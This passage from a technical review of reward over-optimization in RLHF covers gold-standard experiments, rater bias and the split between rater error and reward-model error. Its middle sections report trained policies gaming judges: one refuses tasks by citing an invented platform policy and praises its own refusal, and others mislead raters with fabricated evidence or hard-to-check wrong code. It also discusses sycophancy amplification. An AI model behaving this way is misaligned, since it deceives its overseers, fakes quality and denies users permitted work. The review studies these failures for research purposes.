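The laws differ because Gao's formulas describe how one fitted proxy performs as the policy moves further from its starting point, while the newer law gives the best gain available from a certain amount of data when developers stop at the right point. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues found that point using gold scores, which developers with only a proxy don't have.

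Their theoretical proxy also can't be over-optimized in expectation. It gives each response its average gold score given the data, as Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse does. The proxy therefore predicts any policy's gold score correctly on average, so a larger KL budget can't lower the best policy's average gold score. Real proxies are neural networks that fit the comparisons without this correction, and Gao's b measures the resulting over-optimization. The theorem supports the claim that raising the budget beyond about log(pM) brings no further benefit, but it doesn't show that doing so is harmful.

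The theory also fits the experiments only loosely. In the theory, developers learn nothing about a response that appears in no comparison, but in the experiments every test prompt and answer was new to the proxy. To reconcile the two, one has to read each "response" as a type of answer that recurs across prompts, and p as a measure of how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another. Aouad and colleagues call the relationship between the theory and the experiments an analogy. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train policies or use human preferences.

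### What the gold score stands for

In all these experiments with gold labels, the label is right by definition. If the gold model scores long answers higher, long answers count as better. The gap between proxy and gold scores therefore contains no human bias and measures only how well the proxy reproduces the gold model on familiar and unfamiliar outputs.

The riddle shows an error that the gold score doesn't capture, because the pothole scored higher than "a sponge," the right answer. Going from 10 candidates to 30,000 therefore raised the gold score, though a person would say that it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

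Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Real feedback can also lead to over-optimization when the labels differ from what people want. The researchers mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. The raters' labels were wrong in such cases, so even a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would have been wrong.

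For the same reason, the measured peak probably comes later than the real one would. If a human bias adds to the proxy's own errors, optimization has more error to exploit. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble one another. The gold model and all the proxies came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have overrated some of the same outputs, and comparing their scores would not reveal those shared errors.

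*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines why trained models tend to agree with users. It assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can take any form, so the learned reward has no fitting error. The reward still picks up any systematic tilt towards agreement in the raters' preferences, and optimization can then amplify it. Gao's experiments have fitting errors but no biased raters, while ordinary feedback training has both.

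### Adding noise and bias to the labels

The most direct way to study rater error with a gold model is to corrupt the labels but evaluate with the unchanged gold model. Most attempts have used random noise.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for training on feedback. To imitate a group of people, they prompted several language models to act as 13 annotators, then flipped 25% of the preferences at random. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 comparisons from each of three sources: paid human raters, the noisy simulated group, and a single GPT-4 prompt. The same kind of rater that supplied the comparisons also evaluated the results, without the added flips.

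Win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued with human labels and with noisy simulated labels, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 annotator. A researcher who relied on that annotator would have greatly overestimated how long one could optimize before win rates fell.

The GPT-4 annotator was no worse at predicting human preferences. It agreed with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But it was much more consistent. A single GPT-4 judgment differed from the majority of three others from GPT-4 only 10% of the time, while the same measure was 35% for people and 43% for the noisy group. Over-optimization was strongest when 13 annotators were combined with random flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

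This is consistent with the earlier finding that random errors cancel out, because with only 10,000 comparisons some of them can remain as fixed errors in the reward model. Noise that would be harmless in a larger dataset can therefore make over-optimization start earlier.

Gao's labels were perfectly consistent and over-optimization still occurred, so consistent labels don't prevent it in general. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward models were larger than any of Gao's proxies, so its experiment with GPT-4's labels may not have reached the peak.

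AlpacaFarm also provides a rare check of a simulated standard against human judgment. Reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but people saw no improvement. In their comparisons, the starting model won 44% of the time and the trained model 43%. The model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50% of the time, and the one trained on human labels won 55%.

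The simulated and human rankings of the trained models and several existing ones had a correlation of 0.98. The simulator is therefore more useful for choosing a training method than for judging whether a particular model has improved.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used the same random flips in its AlpacaFarm data. The 25% label noise was meant to make the labels more realistic, as in Coste and colleagues' earlier study of ensembles. Random flips may reproduce how often raters disagree, but not any pattern in their mistakes. A shared bias can go unnoticed even when the annotators are realistic. Both the paid raters and the simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Because the same preference shaped the labels and the evaluation, length counted as quality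 in the experiment.

Researchers have injected systematic bias less often, and mostly for other purposes. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) marked the longer answer as the winner in a fifth of 15,000 human comparisons. This changed only 6.56% of all the labels, because people had already chosen the longer answer about two-thirds of the time. The study was testing a method of finding biased labels, so it doesn't show how optimization would have amplified the bias.

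*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) is more directly relevant. It uses two datasets designed to elicit known errors in human judgment, and describes ordinary feedback training on such data as collapsing towards the biased preferences.

A reward model can also become biased toward a feature for which the rater has no preference. In one experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the policy that wrote the training answers tended to include the word "AI" in its better ones, and the reward model learned to reward the word itself. On 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content, one with the word and one without, it scored the answer with the word higher 76.9% of the time. Three methods designed to make reward models more robust didn't remove the preference, and with one of them the rate was 96.8%.

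This is causal Goodhart, and it could arise in a gold-standard experiment even if every label were right. The word was correlated with better answers in the training data, so a perfect rater would have chosen those answers too. A gold model whose scores don't depend on the word would reveal the problem as soon as a policy began adding the word to poor answers.

These studies cover random noise well but systematic bias poorly. The missing experiment would train policies on two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random in one set and by a human-like rule in the other, and track the uncorrupted gold score for both.

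### Policies that fool the gold judge

A gold-standard experiment also needs the gold model to stay accurate on the outputs that optimization produces. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a policy that scored well with both the training judge and the gold judge by writing useless answers.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller judges, which supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning.

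Policies trained against judges that scored directly ended with nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their gold scores followed the familiar curve, rising and then falling. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 of the examples the researchers inspected, so the rising gold score did not mean that the reasoning judges had solved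 the problem, although such a curve is usually read that way.

The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and several further revisions failed to stop them. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5 received. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on them using similar tricks.

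A training judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies trained with it would keep improving by the gold standard. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason without imitating it scored 86.0. Policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge kept improving in gold score, while those trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge showed the usual decline.

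This may have happened because the smaller judge, in learning to reason like the gold judge, also acquired some of its weaknesses. An answer that exploited the smaller judge would then often exploit the gold judge too. Comparing the two judges' scores can't reveal an error they share, just as agreement within an ensemble can't reveal an error shared by its members. In Gao's experiments, a falling gold score was good evidence of over-optimization, but here the gold score rose as the answers became useless, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

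## Telling rater error from fitting and extrapolation error

Gold-standard experiments leave out rater error by design. When people supply the labels, a bad output can score highly either because the reward model mispredicted the raters or because it correctly predicted that they would like the output. These errors need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Splitting the error

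Let R be the score that raters would give an output on average. As before, U is the reward model's score and V is true quality, with all three on a common scale. The total error is

U − V = (U − R) + (R − V)

The term R − V is rater error. The term U − R is the difference between the reward model and the raters. It is called fitting error on outputs like those in the reward model's training data and extrapolation error on outputs unlike them. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of output, but policy training tends to push outputs from the first kind to the second. A rater's occasional lapses aren't part of R − V if they average out, but they add to fitting error when there are few labels.

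The invented figures below are averages over the outputs of one policy at three stages of training.

| | Before training | Light optimization | Heavy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score (U) | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Raters' score (R) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| True quality (V) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Reward-model error (U − R) | 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Rater error (R − V) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

After heavy optimization, the reward model accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points of error. A perfect copy of the raters would remove those 2.5 points but still overrate the optimized outputs by 0.7.

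The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose raters overrate flattery by one point, but the reward model was trained on too few flattering answers to learn this. Its total error on those answers is then zero. If the developers collect more labels, the fitting error shrinks but the result gets worse, because the reward model learns the raters' preference and the policy starts to flatter.

More labels of the same kind reduce fitting error, and so does a larger reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured both effects in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

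Some of the remaining disagreement comes from raters disagreeing with one another rather than from fitting error. On summaries of news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The reward model may still have had more to learn. If all the pairs were equally clear, this level of agreement would mean that each rater sides with the majority 79% of the time, and a perfect predictor of the majority would agree with individual raters equally often. If instead raters all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no predictor could beat 66.9%. Both cases are consistent with the agreement figures.

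Reducing extrapolation error requires fresh ratings of the current policy's outputs, because more ratings of old outputs provide little information about new kinds of output. Neither fresh ratings nor more ratings of old outputs reduce rater error. Reducing it requires raters with more time, better tools, clearer instructions or more expertise.

Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. In an earlier project, people had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures use the researchers' judgment as the standard for true quality, so they would not reveal any mistake that raters and researchers shared.

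### Why low error on the training data isn't enough

A reward model can have almost no average error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose it matches the raters exactly except on one output in 10,000. The raters score ordinary outputs 0 and these rare ones −5, but the reward model gives the rare ones +5. Its mean error is only 0.001, and a random sample of 1,000 test outputs has a 90% chance of including none of the rare ones.

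Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights outputs by e^(U/β), as before. At β = 1, the rare outputs make up 1.5% of what the policy produces. At β = 0.5, they make up 69%, and the raters' average score falls from about 0 to −3.4. The reward model's average score rises by the same amount.

A low training error still limits the error after optimization if the amount of optimization is limited. If optimization makes no output more than M times as likely as before, the mean size of the error can grow at most M-fold. In best-of-n sampling, M is at most n, so with a mean error of 0.001 and 100 candidates, the selected outputs have a mean error of at most 0.1. With 10,000 candidates the limit is 10, which is too high to give any protection here. A small enough training error is therefore sufficient for any fixed amount of optimization, but no training error above zero is sufficient for every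 amount.

### Asking the same raters again

Developers can measure a reward model's error on optimized outputs by asking the kind of people who supplied its training labels to judge those outputs. Stiennon and colleagues did this with an early version of their reward model. They trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

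Under light optimization, raters liked the summaries better, as the reward model predicted. With more optimization, their preference fell further below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

Since the raters rejected these summaries, the error was in the reward model. It was probably mostly extrapolation error, because the predictions held up under light optimization and failed as the policies moved away from their starting point. The experiment doesn't fully separate extrapolation error from fitting error, since an early reward model also had fewer labels to learn from.

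A measure's accuracy on one policy's outputs may not carry over to another's, even without heavy optimization. Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on outputs from models trained only on examples, but about 50%, no better than chance, on outputs from models trained on feedback. Their learned reward models still agreed with raters about 62% of the time on this second set of outputs.

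Asking the same raters again can't reveal rater error, because a bias in the labels will usually reappear in the evaluation. A preference for length may be an example. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an article about the same project, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models converged on the longest length allowed. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for the largest model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Whether those 5 points are error depends on the designers' standard, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

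Another of their tests shows how much of the length preference came from the reward model itself. Raters made small edits that improved existing summaries, and the researchers checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher and how often a separate group of people preferred it.

| Edits | People prefer the edited version | Reward model prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| All improving edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
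| Improving edits that shorten the summary | 76.4% | 62.6% |

The reward model did almost as well as people across all edits, but 14 points worse than people when the better version was shorter. It had apparently turned the raters' mild preference for length into a stronger one. More comparisons in which the shorter summary is better might fix this added bias, but better raters would not necessarily do so.

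### Comparing raters with the truth

Isolating rater error requires comparing raters' verdicts with a more trustworthy standard on the same outputs, without using the reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues made this comparison before and after training, using the time-limited raters described earlier.

They trained one policy to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming policy when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

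Thirty-five people then judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The raters' verdicts differed between the two sets of outputs, although true accuracy was nearly the same.

| Training reward | Change in rater approval | Raters' overall error rate | Raters' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
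| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The figures usually quoted from this study, 24% for questions and 18% for programs, are percentage-point increases in the false positive rate. In relative terms, raters approved wrong answers about 59% more often and wrong programs about 62% more often. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

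Less careful rating doesn't seem to explain it either. Raters used the full three minutes per question in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds versus 540). The outputs had become harder to judge. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. Wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

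The policies had never trained on these raters' verdicts, so they must have learned something from the training reward that also worked on people. For programs, the link is fairly clear. Passing the two simplest tests correlated with a rater's verdict at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters, while passing all the tests correlated at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded policies for being correct by the full standard, accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less.

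### Was the training setup realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect came from flaws in the training code. For question answering, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o, which they used as a checker, judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

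Using the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while true accuracy slipped. The trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read passages of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

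With the full passages restored and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. So the missing text explains most of the difference in what the policy learned, although the choice of model and the reasoning step also mattered.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortening inputs is common outside the largest laboratories, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but their raters did have the passage, though only three minutes to search it. The reward model therefore lacked information that the raters could use, so this is partly reward-model error. A policy's inability to see the relevant text is a separate problem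 that would remain even with a perfect evaluator.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their critique leaves intact the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. It weakens the claim that ordinary feedback training produces this effect, because training puts less pressure on a policy to give convincing wrong answers if it can learn to give correct ones. The critique affects the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. Nobody in this exchange has rerun the programming experiment without these limits.

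### Biases in the ratings themselves

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo looked for rater error without training a policy. They had language models write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark the errors. Assertive wording skewed the raters' perception of factual errors, and Wen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound confident. Overall preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The study also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback raises assertiveness disproportionately.

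Repeating a question to the same person detects a different problem, inconsistency in that person's own answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated or similar items in two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. One rater had given the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

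In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. For requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In a broader count from the same study, 36% of ratings of similar pairs were inconsistent. That figure is less informative because four of the seven pairs differed in meaning and should have received different scores.

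Averaging more ratings would not fully remove the effect of such inconsistency, because it is not pure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

The result shows that a seemingly neutral decision about data quality can move the labels in one direction, but it doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right. Part of the relationship may be mechanical, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether the filtered labels would produce a better reward model. They also note that consistency checks miss raters who interpret a criterion differently but consistently, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes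 it to mean comforting.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) instead treat the raters' choices as correct and measure how a reward model departs from them. They studied an open reward model before and after it was trained on 160,800 pairs of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They propose three measures.

*Feature imprint* estimates how much a feature of the text adds to the score. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features, and the researchers then fitted

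score = constant for the prompt + Σ β_f · (1 if the text has feature f, otherwise 0)

The coefficient β_f is the imprint of feature f. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to +2.09 after it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquence still counted in a text's favor, although the labels weren't meant to reward it.

*Alignment resistance* is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected dialogue above the chosen one. It was 26% after training, including 8% of pairs that the model had ranked correctly before. *Alignment robustness* is how the model's rankings change when someone rewrites the text without meaning to change its value. Rewriting dialogues in a more positive tone made misrankings more likely.

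GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it misranked both times. Many of the disputed labels may therefore be ambiguous or wrong, so the 26% shouldn't be read as reward-model error. The labels may also be right, if the two models share a mistake. Alignment resistance can't settle this because it has no measure of true quality.

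### How optimization amplifies a mild preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for how much optimization amplifies a rater bias, assuming the reward model has no fitting error. The formula covers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and each response either agrees with it or corrects it.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy's odds of agreeing are

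new odds = old odds × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(U/β) over the starting policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 60% of the time in every pair they compare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing response then scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher, and optimization multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β). While the raters' preference stays at 60%, a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 56% at β = 0.25 and 94% at β = 0.1.

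The effect is much smaller if the starting policy rarely agrees with false beliefs, as when it is confident of the facts. The same training at β = 0.1 then raises the rate of agreement from 0.1% to only 5.5%.

How often raters side with the user isn't enough to predict whether training will increase or reduce agreement. When optimization is weak, the direction depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, so training reduces agreement. When optimization is strong, the highest-scoring responses dominate, and the direction can change again.

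The researchers tested the second half of this account, the step from reward to behavior. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest.

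The researchers did not collect human ratings of these responses, so the experiment doesn't show that the raters caused the tilt. Some of it could be fitting or extrapolation error, especially since the responses came from a model instructed to agree or disagree and may be unlike the reward models' training data. Sharma and colleagues, whom the paper cites, provide separate evidence of a rater bias. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

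The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after the model had become too flattering. The sycophancy paper cites OpenAI as blaming a regression in behavior on too much weight given to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from hired raters. A user who gives a thumbs up may be accurately reporting that an answer was pleasant to read, but this is still rater error if the designers wanted the answer to be useful a week later.

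The paper suggests that users might be worse judges here because they rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who writes a prompt containing a false belief is likely to hold that belief, and so to prefer answers that agree with it. An independent rater is less likely to hold it. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of each agreeing response when that number is positive. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41 points at any β, exactly the value the raters put on agreement. The correction removes the effect of a rater error without replacing the raters, but developers need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit those instead.

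### Measurements for attributing a failure

If a newly trained policy scores well but its answers are bad, the training team can find the source of the error by scoring the same outputs in several ways.

| Comparison | Outputs to use | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with held-out ratings | Those of the policy that supplied the training data | Fitting error |
| Reward model with new ratings | Those of the trained policy | Extrapolation error, plus any remaining fitting error |
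| Ordinary ratings with careful ones | Those of the trained policy | Rater error |
| Ordinary ratings with careful ones | Those of the starting policy | Rater error that existed before training |
| Two ratings by the same person, weeks apart | Either | Inconsistency within a rater |

The new ratings have to come from the same kind of raters who labelled the training data, working with the same instructions and time limits. If the team uses experts instead, the comparison will mix rater error with reward-model error. Raters also shouldn't know which policy produced an output.

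Before collecting any ratings, the team should check what text the policy and the reward model actually received. The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment was largely about this, and checking takes far less time than running a human study.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in a rate near 50%, a team needs to rate about 400 outputs from each policy. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,600. When measuring the false positive rate, only wrong outputs count towards these totals.

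If the team suspects that a particular feature, such as length or a confident tone, biases the scores, it can estimate the feature's effect separately on the reward model's scores, ordinary ratings and careful ratings. SEAL estimates such effects only for reward models. Suppose that, on a common scale, an extra 100 words adds 0.9 points to the reward model's score, 0.4 to the ordinary rating and 0.1 to the careful rating. The ordinary raters then contribute 0.3 points of the length bias, and the reward model adds another 0.5.

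Another check is to fit a new reward model to fresh ratings of the trained policy's outputs, then retrain the policy from its original starting point. If the failure disappears, extrapolation error was probably the main cause. If it returns and the raters still favor it, the problem is in the raters, and another round of the same kind of ratings won't help.

The careful ratings are the weakest part of this scheme, because experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyzes a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts judged each pair of answers, and they disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. When experts disagree, a team can't treat one expert's verdict as true quality. A team can draw much firmer conclusions about rater error on tasks with a definite answer, such as programs with thorough tests, than on open-ended writing.
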